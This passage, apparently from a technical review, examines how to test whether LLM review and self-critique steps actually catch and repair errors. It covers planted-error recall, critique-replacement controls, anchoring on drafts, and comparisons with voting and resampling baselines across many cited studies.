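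After a planted-error test, a developer should collect drafts the author model has just written, grade a random sample, and calculate the reviewer's recall on the wrong ones. If the pipeline reviews drafts in the same conversation that produced them, the test must do the same. This takes more effort than planting errors because natural errors are rarer and someone has to find them. If recall is 95 percent on planted errors and 60 percent on natural ones, 60 percent is the better estimate of how the pipeline will perform.

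### An experiment that would settle the question

No experiment so far separates the effect of authorship from the effects of the draft's position in the conversation, the question's difficulty and the reviewer's general strictness. A decisive experiment would use tasks that a program can grade and several models, each serving as both author and reviewer.

Each author would review its drafts in the conversation where it wrote them and again in a new one. The other models would review the same drafts in a new conversation and with the draft placed in their own earlier turn. For each setting, the researchers would calculate J, the recall minus the false-rejection rate, and then compare the changes:

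authorship effect = (author's J in a new conversation − author's J in the original one) − (other models' J in a new conversation − their J with the draft in their earlier turn)

Suppose the author's J falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when it reviews in the original conversation, and the other models' J falls from 0.60 to 0.55 when the draft is in their earlier turn. The position of the draft would explain 0.05 of the author's loss, and authorship would explain the other 0.10. Each model is compared with itself, so a strict reviewer would not distort the result as it could in Guey and Bougault's experiment.

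To measure favouritism in a new conversation, the researchers would compare the author's recall on its wrong drafts with that of other models that also failed the same questions. Roytburg and colleagues used the same control for judges.

The reviewers should judge every draft as a whole, then decide whether to accept a specific edit to it, with harmful edits mixed in among the good ones. If authorship affected the judgments of whole drafts but not the decisions about edits, that would confirm that models overlook their own errors but accept help in fixing them.

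The experiment would need far more than 85 drafts. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80 to 70 percent, it would need about 290 wrong drafts in each of two independent groups. Reviewing the same drafts in both settings could reduce that number, but separating the effect of authorship from that of position would raise it again, because that means comparing two differences instead of two rates.

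## Whether the critique causes the revision

A reviewer can find an error and still have no effect on the result. In Tanveer's self-review, the author kept its answer after 24 of 59 rejections. An answer can also improve because the author solves the problem again, which looks the same in a log as a repair caused by the critique.

### An accurate reviewer with little influence

Yang and colleagues tracked what happened to objections on 4,181 olympiad problems from a cleaned version of Omni-MATH. They compared two systems in which one model, gpt-oss-120b, filled every role.

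The first system is a pipeline in which a planner outlines an approach, an executor writes the answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with a diagnosis. The executor receives the diagnosis in a separate part of its prompt, marked as advice. The second system is a discussion among three peers. Once they have a proposed answer, any of them can reject it or suggest a replacement, and all three must approve an answer before the system submits it. Both systems could submit up to three answers per problem, and a grader gave them a hint after each failure.

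| Measure | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of objections | 0.861 | 0.644 |
| Recall | 0.754 | 0.872 |
| Neglect rate | 0.488 | 0.262 |
| Coupling rate | 0.336 | 0.935 |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 0.051 | 0.286 |
| Right answers kept after a mistaken objection | 0.921 | 0.708 |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The coupling rate is uptake measured only on objections to wrong answers. The next answer differed after 1,766 of 5,253 such objections in the pipeline and 4,876 of 5,214 in the discussion. The reviewer-guided repair rate is the share of these objections that led to a right answer. Yang and colleagues call an objection to a wrong answer useful even if its diagnosis of the error is mistaken.

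In the paper's formula, the neglect rate is the share of wrong first answers that are still the same when the review ends. This includes errors the reviewer never noticed, so the rate overstates how often the executor ignored criticism. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of the wrong answers.

The pipeline's reviewer judged answers better than the peers in the discussion did. The published figures imply that the reviewer rejected about 22 percent of right answers, while the peers rejected about 51 percent. J, the recall minus the false-rejection rate, was therefore roughly 0.53 for the pipeline and 0.36 for the discussion. Yet the pipeline repaired far fewer of the errors its reviewer found.

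Low uptake explains only part of that gap. The repair rate is uptake multiplied by the share of changed answers that are right, which was 15.1 percent in the pipeline and 30.6 percent in the discussion:

pipeline: 0.336 × 0.151 = 0.051

discussion: 0.935 × 0.306 = 0.286

If the pipeline had changed its answers as often as the discussion did, and its changes had succeeded at their actual rate, it would have repaired about 14 percent of the errors, still only half the share that the discussion repaired.

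One of the paper's examples shows why uptake and repair need separate counts. The task was to find the largest starting value for which a certain sequence stays bounded, and the executor answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline submitted 1 anyway. Yang and colleagues present this as a correct review that had no effect. But the right answer was 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger than the reviewer's value, so following the advice would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

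The pipeline's tendency to keep its answers after criticism also protected the right ones. Within each attempt, review raised the share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the discussion. These gains are much closer than the repair rates suggest. The discussion changed more right answers to wrong ones and had fewer errors to repair. The paper's rates imply that about 41 percent of the discussion's answers were wrong before review, compared with 64 percent of the pipeline's.

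A system with higher uptake can solve fewer problems. The researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Gemma 3 27B, on 835 of the problems. Uptake was 9 percent in the pipeline and 74 percent in the discussion, but the pipeline solved 65.6 percent of the problems and the discussion solved 58.7 percent.

The two systems also differ in how many rounds they run, what each participant sees, and who approves the answer. In the discussion, the system's rules allow a peer's replacement to become the current answer, so an answer can change even if the model that proposed it doesn't accept the criticism.

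### Forced acknowledgement and a more prominent critique

Yang and colleagues then changed how the critique reached the pipeline's executor and kept the model, the reviewer's instructions and the number of rounds the same.

| Version of the pipeline | Problems solved | Neglect | Uptake | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 0.488 | 0.336 | 0.051 |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 0.792 | 0.200 | 0.032 |
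| Critique in working context | 86.3% | 0.698 | 0.247 | 0.044 |

The paper's main text gives slightly lower uptake for the two new versions (0.175 and 0.227), but the order is the same.

In the forced-acknowledgement version, the executor had to begin its reply by stating what the reviewer had noted, and uptake fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the executor could satisfy the new instruction with that one sentence and then keep its answer. This explains why acknowledgement might not help, but not fully why uptake fell. Developers shouldn't treat a reply that begins by accepting the criticism as evidence that the executor acted on it.

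In the other version, the executor saw the critique alongside its current answer, as part of its working material. This version did better than forced acknowledgement on every measure, and the researchers take that as a sign that direct presentation helps. But the original pipeline is the more natural comparison, and it had higher uptake and repair rates than the new version. The new version solved 1.1 points more problems than the original, a difference that could be chance (p is about 0.15 if the two runs are treated as independent samples). The researchers suggest that the new version may have solved more problems before any objection was needed.

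A more prominent critique also left the executor free to keep its answer, whereas a single peer in the discussion could block a submission. Showing the critique next to the old answer may even have made the critique less effective, since in Ni's experiment a model used correct notes much better when its earlier attempt was absent.

### Tests that separate cause from coincidence

Uptake includes answers that would have changed without any criticism. To find out whether the critique causes the revision, a developer has to alter the critique while keeping the draft, the author and the request to revise the same. The tests below are ordered from weakest to strongest.

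| Test | Prediction for a rubber stamp | Prediction for a working reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the review stage | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Replace the critique with "no problems found" | As many repairs as before | Few repairs beyond those the author makes unaided |
| Replace it with generic advice | As many repairs as before | Fewer repairs, unless the verdict alone was enough |
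| Replace it with a critique of another draft | As many repairs as before | Fewer repairs |
| Supply the true error | Many more repairs, if the author can use criticism | Few more repairs |

The replacement tests are for reviewers that raise objections. A reviewer that approves everything has no objections to replace, and the problem already shows in its recall.

Removing the stage is easy, but it removes a model call as well as the critique, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing either. The replacement tests avoid this by still asking the author to revise. Suppose the critique is that the leap-year function fails for 1900. The developer sends the same function back several times, in separate conversations, with a different message in place of that critique. In one, the developer writes that the reviewer found no problems. In another, the developer writes only that the function is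 wrong and needs correcting. In a third, the developer includes a real critique of a different function, such as one that sorts dates.

Replacing the critique with "No problems found" removes both its verdict and its reasons. Generic advice keeps the verdict, so any repairs the author no longer makes depended on the reasons. A critique of another draft also keeps the length, tone and detail of a real review, and lacks only relevance. This makes it the best control for the possibility that any expert-sounding objection prompts the author to think harder. It should come from a different problem of the same kind, because a critique of another answer to the same problem could give away the solution. An irrelevant critique might also confuse the author, so the developer should compare its results with those for generic advice.

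Someone who knows the right answer supplies the true error by describing the mistake without giving the solution. This tests the author more than the reviewer. If the author still can't fix the draft, a better reviewer won't help much.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 100 wrong drafts, and the author revises each one after five different kinds of feedback. The author repairs 22 drafts after "no problems found", 25 after generic advice, 24 after a critique of another draft, 40 after the real critique and 60 after a description of the true error. The reviewer's reasons would then account for about 15 of the 40 repairs, and the rest would have happened without them. A perfect critique would add another 20. A developer would need about 150 drafts in each of two separate groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 25 and 40 percent.

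### Removing the review or the critique

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) removed a review stage from an agent that looks for security flaws. In the full system, a second model checks each finding against its evidence, and fixed rules apply the verdict before the finding enters the report. Moutesidis pre-registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before the first run. The agent examined a deliberately vulnerable practice website ten times with the stage and ten times without it, in random order and with a fresh copy of the site each time.

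The median precision, the share of reported findings that were real, was 47.1 percent with the stage and 35.3 percent without it (p = 0.0087). A rubber stamp would not have changed precision. The result is provisional because another model judged the findings and a check by people is still pending. The judging model did not know which version had produced the findings. However, the agent's instructions stated whether the stage was active, which could have affected its behaviour.

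The first experiment removed the checking model and the fixed rules together, so Moutesidis ran a second one that separated them. On the same website, median precision was 40.0 percent with neither, 31.2 percent with only the rules, 44.4 percent with only the model and 50.0 percent with both. This suggests that the model accounted for most of the improvement, though each figure comes from only five runs. The stage mainly filtered findings, so neither experiment shows whether a critique can improve a draft.

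A closer test removes the critique and keeps the revision. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed this comparison as a check on whether critiques are useful. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) calls the difference in scores the critique gain:

critique gain = score with a critique − score when the reviser sees only the draft

Bai and colleagues ran such a comparison by having models rewrite harmful replies either directly or after a written critique. Another model, trained on human judgements, scored how harmless the results were. Critiques helped smaller models, but larger ones scored almost the same without them. The researchers also read samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies.

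If a large model revises equally well without a critique, the most likely reason is that the request to revise already told it to remove harmful content. The model could follow that instruction without first writing down what was wrong. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but in this case the critique may not explain why the model made its changes.

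In mathematics, Bilal and colleagues found that a written critique improved the revised answers in most of their tests.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found a clearer benefit in simulated shopping and science tasks. Agents consistently earned more reward on a second attempt when a critic had diagnosed the first than when they started again with the same computing budget. However, agents that started again had neither the critique nor the first attempt to work from, so some of the benefit may have come from having a draft to improve.

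### Replacing the critique

Madaan and colleagues compared their usual specific feedback with generic feedback and with no feedback at all. ChatGPT did the first two tasks in the table and GPT-3.5 did the third. The code score is the percentage of programs the model sped up, and the other two scores are based on which outputs judges preferred.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
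|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback was best on every task, as expected if the content of a critique matters. For code, though, the differences were small. ChatGPT had sped up 23.9 percent of the programs before any review. Specific feedback added 3.6 points to that figure, and generic feedback added 2.1. Generic advice such as "Improve the efficiency of the code" was therefore enough to produce more than half of the gain.

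The zero for sentiment reversal may be weaker evidence for feedback than it appears, because even generic feedback can restate the task. Without it, the model may have had no indication of what to change. A clearer request to revise might then have recovered some of the loss, just as a better first prompt removed the benefit of review in Huang and colleagues' word-list experiment.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the reasons given in a critique matter. It used questions that a model had repeatedly failed, so a lucky second attempt was unlikely. Step-by-step critiques led to far more successful revisions than a bare verdict that the answer was wrong. Adding the right answer to the verdict made little difference.

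No published experiment appears to have swapped critiques between drafts in a working review step. That test is a proposal with no reported result.

The nearest equivalent is *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025), which swapped critiques in training data. It compared three versions of a training set of about 10,000 problems, with the same wrong answers and corrections in each. One version had relevant critiques, one had real critiques of unrelated problems, and one repeated a fixed statement that the answer was incorrect. On school mathematics, models trained on these versions scored 85.5, 85.6 and 85.7 percent respectively. The model had scored 85.3 percent before training, so this benchmark left little room for a difference. The same three conditions would work well in a live test if the author model often gets the tasks wrong.

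### When the feedback is right and the answer is still wrong

If the model that wrote a draft reliably acted on good criticism, a developer could concentrate on improving the reviewer. Some early evidence supports that approach. Madaan and colleagues read 70 cases from their code and mathematics tasks, half successes and half failures. They attributed 94 percent of the failures to bad feedback and 6 percent to the model misapplying good feedback. But in a third of the successes, the feedback was partly wrong, so the model must have found at least some of the solution on its own.

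A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, had trouble even with correct feedback. It often repeated its first output or invented a conversation instead of revising.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this much more thoroughly by using programs as reviewers. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation and raised no false objections. If a paragraph was 12 words too long, for example, the feedback included the current length, the required length and an instruction to delete 12 words. Each model could revise up to eight times.

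The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed, with 480 tasks of each kind.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4 percent for the weakest model to 99.8 percent for the strongest. The best models almost always followed exact feedback, so language models are not inherently unable to do so. But a developer who uses a cheaper model as the author can't assume it will follow feedback as reliably.

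The gap remained when Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same drafts on the exact-length task, so better first drafts don't explain it. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B completed 84.6 percent of the tasks and Qwen3 14B completed 15.8 percent. Llama's advantage over the three models it was compared with ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points.

In the failed attempts, the model often did not respond to the feedback. In 79 to 90 percent of them, depending on the kind of task, it produced an exact copy of an earlier draft at least once. About 50 to 70 percent ended with three identical drafts in a row. A pipeline that checks for identical drafts could catch many of these failures without access to the right answer.

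Clearing the conversation helped only partly. When Llama 3.1 8B had begun to repeat itself, the researchers removed the earlier drafts and feedback but kept the current ones. The share of next drafts that were new rose by 42 percentage points, but final success rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7 percent. For GLM-4 9B, final success rose by 5 points, to 8.3 percent. On other tasks and models, clearing the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

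Counting words is an unusual skill, and some models may have failed to follow the feedback because they lacked it. Models can also fail to use good criticism on ordinary questions. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), which Jiang and colleagues cite, models kept giving wrong answers despite specific critiques from a reviewer that had the correct answers.

A critique's usefulness depends partly on which model receives it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on writing tasks by changing one model at a time. When they gave the same draft and critique to a larger author model, it followed the critique more closely and improved the text more. When they kept the author model the same and used a larger reviewer model, the critiques scored higher for quality, but on average the author model followed them no more closely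 and improved the text by about the same amount.

The larger author models might also have improved the drafts more even without a critique, which the experiment didn't test. Models also did the scoring. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose a reviewer by how good its critiques look. Kim and colleagues trained a small reviewer using a score that took into account whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the author model followed it, and whether that part of the text improved. This reviewer, with 8 billion parameters, produced better results than one with 120 billion that hadn't been trained this way.

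## Whether the gain comes from reviewing or from the extra model call

Researchers usually judge a review step by comparing accuracy after the review with the accuracy of the drafts. But a review adds at least one model call, and the reviewer may be a better model than the author. Either could raise accuracy even if the reviewer never found an error in a draft. To separate these causes, a developer has to use the same amount of compute without a review and check whether the answers are just as accurate.

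### The gain over the author and the gain over the stronger model

In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They chose 12 pairs of models in each of four domains: mathematics (2,500 questions), knowledge (2,500 questions), code (832 tasks) and reasoning (901 questions). Each model in a pair reviewed the other's draft answers and wrote the final ones, which gave 96 review directions across the 48 pairs. Programs graded every answer.

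They calculated two gains for each direction:

gain over the author = accuracy after review − author's accuracy alone

gain over the stronger model = accuracy after review − accuracy of the better model alone

A review can improve on the draft and still score lower than the reviewer would have scored alone. Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.9 percent of the mathematics questions correctly, and Qwen3-8B's review raised this by 33.2 points, to about 74 percent. But Qwen3-8B scored 80.6 percent when it answered the questions itself, so the pipeline did 6.4 points worse than a single call to the reviewer. Zhang and Shrestha call this kind of gain capability transfer, because the reviewer supplies right answers that it could have given without seeing the draft.

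The table sorts the 96 directions by their 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Accuracy after review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the author alone | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the author | 5 | 18 |
| Better than the author, worse than the stronger model | 22 | – |
| Better than the author, level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
| Better than the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

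Only 9 of the 96 directions beat the stronger model alone, and one or two of those could be due to chance because there were so many intervals. When the stronger model reviewed, accuracy was on average 7.6 points higher than the author model's but 3.1 points lower than the reviewer's own. When the weaker model reviewed, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's score on code by 12 points.

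Seven of the nine successes came from a weaker model reviewing a model that scored at most 7 points higher. These reviewers succeeded mainly by leaving correct answers intact. Among similarly matched pairs, the reviews that helped kept 92 percent of the answers that only the author model could get right, while the reviews that hurt kept 72 percent.

### Anchoring on the draft

A stronger model can score lower when it reviews a draft than when it answers alone, because it anchors on the draft, staying close to the answer it was shown. One question was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama-3.1-8B's draft listed the primes only up to 29 and gave 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own. When it reviewed Llama's draft, it correctly wrote that it needed the primes up to 31, but then copied Llama's list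 and answered 10.

When the author model got a question wrong that the reviewer could answer alone, the final answer was right only 40 percent of the time with a stronger reviewer and 17 percent with a weaker one. In more than half of the cases where the final answer was wrong, it was the same wrong answer the author had given.

The 7.6-point average gain from stronger reviewers came almost entirely from capability transfer. Questions that only the reviewer could answer alone added 8.4 points, questions that only the author could answer alone subtracted 1.8, and questions that both models got right or both got wrong alone added 0.9. This calculation may underestimate real checking, because it counts a right answer as transfer even if the reviewer reached it by finding the author's mistake.

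Telling the reviewer to solve the question before reading the draft did not help. In four directions, reviewers kept 55 percent of their right answers with this instruction and 61 percent with the usual prompt. When a reviewer's initial answer was right, its final answer was the same in 143 of 144 cases. But the draft was already in the prompt, and the initial answer was often the one in the draft. A developer who wants an independent answer has to request it in a separate call, without the draft.

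### What the self-review control shows

Reviewers lost correct answers mostly because they saw the other model's draft, not because of the review prompt or the second attempt. In Zhang and Shrestha's control, reviewers that saw their own answers instead kept 99.8 percent of the correct ones on mathematics questions and 91 percent on knowledge questions.

The control is less useful than the total scores for detecting rubber-stamping, because a good reviewer and a rubber stamp both keep right answers. In four tests of 500 questions each, self-review changed the number of correct answers by at most five. The mathematics scores went from 414 to 416 and from 407 to 405, and the knowledge scores went from 318 to 313 and from 281 to 283.

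In the first mathematics test, the model had 86 wrong answers, and self-review gained it only two right answers. Correcting a tenth of the wrong answers while spoiling almost no right ones would have gained it eight or nine. Self-review therefore did almost nothing useful in mathematics. The model may have rubber-stamped its answers, or it may have noticed errors and replaced them with other wrong answers.

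The knowledge results look different. The models changed some right answers to wrong ones but finished with nearly the same totals, so they must have corrected almost as many answers as they spoiled. A model that partly answered the questions again could produce this result, but a reviewer that approved everything could not. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs the reviewer's recall and the revision rate for wrong drafts.

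### What else the budget for self-review could buy

The fair comparison for self-review is a resampling baseline, in which the same model uses the review's share of compute to generate new independent answers. A second answer doesn't raise average accuracy unless the pipeline has a way to choose between the two. With three or more answers, the pipeline can take a majority vote.

Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently each time. A draft, a critique and a revision take three calls. If the model instead answers three times and the majority answer is used, at least two answers will be right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4 percent. A review that raises accuracy from 70 to 75 percent would be a worse use of the three calls than voting. In practice, voting usually gains less than this, because models repeat many of their mistakes.

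In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) made this comparison with three Qwen2.5 models on 150 school mathematics questions and 150 harder ones from MATH-500. One of the methods was Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and revision. Mirzaei counted every token the model wrote and estimated what a vote would have scored with the same number of tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

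| Model and questions | Single answer | Self-Refine | Vote using as many tokens as Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school mathematics | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, school mathematics | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, school mathematics | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer while using about five or six times as many tokens. Either the reviews almost never changed whether an answer was correct, or they broke as many correct answers as they fixed. Voting did better in every setting, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. A limit on answer length also favoured voting on MATH-500, because a vote can succeed even if some of its answers are cut off.

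Comparing methods at equal token use can miss a rubber stamp that uses very few tokens. Mirzaei also tested Reflexion, a method that retries only if the model marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked all 300 of its answers right and never retried. Reflexion still compared well with sampling on this model because it used barely more tokens than a single answer. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect and retry, it scored below the vote. Developers should report how often a review step acts as well as how it compares at equal token use.

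In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) gave revision and voting the same computing budget for each question, whereas "Refining Over Resampling" had adjusted its results for the extra computation. They told models to copy a solution exactly if it needed no correction, and 49 percent of first revisions were exact copies. Revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

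The revisions ran at a temperature of zero, so a model that copied a solution once would copy it again in every later round. The new method detects the copy, stops revising that solution and uses the remaining budget to generate a new one. It only matched a plain vote on three of five sets of mathematics problems, and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the opposite result. They compared successive passes over one solution with a vote over separate solutions, and the successive passes did better in 43 of 45 settings. In one setting, the passes scored 76.7 percent and the vote scored 30.0 percent. However, each pass or separate solution was limited to 4,096 tokens, and each new pass began with an instruction to continue the analysis. A model working in passes could therefore finish reasoning that the limit had cut off,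 while a separate solution stayed unfinished. That could explain much of the advantage, so the result is weak evidence that the models were correcting errors.

### What else the budget for two models could buy

When the author and reviewer are different models, a developer should compare the pipeline with two baselines: the stronger model alone, and a method that has both models answer independently and then selects one of the answers. In the model pairs Zhang and Shrestha studied, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on an average of 7.5 percent of questions, so perfect selection would add an average of 7.5 points to the stronger model's score.

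Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier to choose between two models' answers, using signals such as the models' confidence, the length of their answers and whether they agreed. It scored 1.2 points above the stronger model alone, 4.2 above review by the stronger model and 2.7 above review by the weaker one. Choosing cost 1.9 times as much as a single call to the stronger model, while review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much, partly because the reviewer had to read the whole draft. The classifier must be trained on questions with known answers, but simply picking the more confident answer instead scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone.

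*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's solutions and their own on 116 programming problems, but could not run the code. The table gives the percentage of solutions that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
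| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, but Claude alone solved two more problems than the pair, at about half the cost (23 cents per problem compared with 44). At least one of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading the code.

GPT-5.5's review of its own work is better evidence for self-review. The review repaired 21 solutions and damaged six, whereas a model that just answered again would repair and damage about equal numbers on average. The review may still have worked mainly by giving the model more time. GPT-5.5 took 38 seconds on a typical first draft, while Claude took 86. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done more of its checking before it answered. They did not test whether GPT-5.5 would have gained as much by reasoning for longer on its first attempt.

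Using a reviewer from another company does not necessarily help either. In Song's planted-error experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Zhang and Shrestha tested small and mid-sized models, mostly with reasoning turned off. A model that reasons at length might check a draft more independently, so they also ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on 500 mathematics questions. Working alone, it answered 482 correctly, up from 414 without reasoning. When it reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's drafts, it kept 93 percent of the correct answers it had found alone and Llama had missed, up from 77 percent. Accuracy after review was still 2.8 points lower than Qwen3-8B's accuracy alone, and 3.0 points lower when it reviewed the stronger Qwen3-32B.

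Reasoning reduced anchoring on the weaker author, which supports part of the objection. Review with reasoning still didn't beat a single call, but the test covered only one reviewer and one kind of question. Xiang and colleagues used much stronger models at a high reasoning setting, and no reviewed pipeline beat Claude alone in their tests either.

Other designs might use reviews more efficiently. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. On one competition, it scored 90.0 percent with about 80 percent fewer tokens than a vote over 20 answers, which scored 90.6 percent.

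### Tasks with no majority to count

Voting works when answers are short enough to match exactly. Two good essays, proofs or programs are rarely identical, so a pipeline can't choose the most common one. Mirzaei acknowledges this and suggests that self-criticism may do better on open-ended work, where the alternative might be to pick a draft arbitrarily.

When code comes with tests, review can still be compared with resampling, because a pipeline can keep requesting new programs until one passes. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared resampling with showing the model its failed program and the test output. After up to eight retries, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9 percent of tasks by starting afresh and 68.8 percent by repairing its own code. Telling the model only that its program was wrong worked just as well as showing it the test output.

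Anchoring probably explains the difference. Across three model sizes, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2 to 14 percent when it couldn't. The disadvantage of seeing it almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, apparently because a better model's failed program is a better starting point. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) also found that repair compares more favourably with resampling as models become more capable.

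A model can score several independent attempts at a proof or compare them in pairs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a knockout tournament that chooses among eight proofs in seven comparisons. Selecting a proof this way is a baseline for reviews that rewrite a draft, but it still involves review because it depends on a model's judgement.

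Even where voting is possible, a pipeline can do better. *Learning to Refine* (2025) trained a model to read four candidate solutions and write a new one. When only one candidate was right, the model reached the right answer 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.8 percent for a vote. When all four were wrong, the model was still right 5.9 percent of the time. The model was trained for this task, so these results don't show what an ordinary review prompt would achieve.

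### Review as a filter

A review can be worth paying for even if it repairs nothing, because the pipeline can send rejected drafts to a person. If that person catches every error, the filter pays for itself when:

error rate × recall × cost of releasing an error > cost of review + share rejected × cost of a human check

Suppose 10 percent of drafts are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 60 percent of the wrong drafts and 5 percent of the right ones, or 10.5 percent of all drafts. If each review costs 10 cents and each rejected draft gets a $2 human check, the average cost is 31 cents per draft. Reviewing is then worthwhile if releasing an error costs more than about $5.20. A reviewer that rejected the same number of drafts at random would catch far fewer errors, and would be worthwhile only if releasing an error cost more than about $30.

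A filter also needs a baseline that uses the same amount of compute. The pipeline could use the review call to generate a second independent answer instead, and send the draft to a person when the two answers disagree. That would miss any mistake the model makes consistently, but self-review tends to miss those as well. Lu and colleagues found that models are biased towards accepting wrong solutions when they verify their own work or that of closely related models, and that strong reasoning models gained most from a verifier in another model family.

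*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes how a second verifier can stop false claims of success. In three of 12 cases, a Gemini verifier approved a claimed solution to an open mathematics problem and a GPT verifier rejected it. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. However, the other verifiers approved nothing in the 12 cases, so their rejections don't show whether they would have accepted a correct proof.
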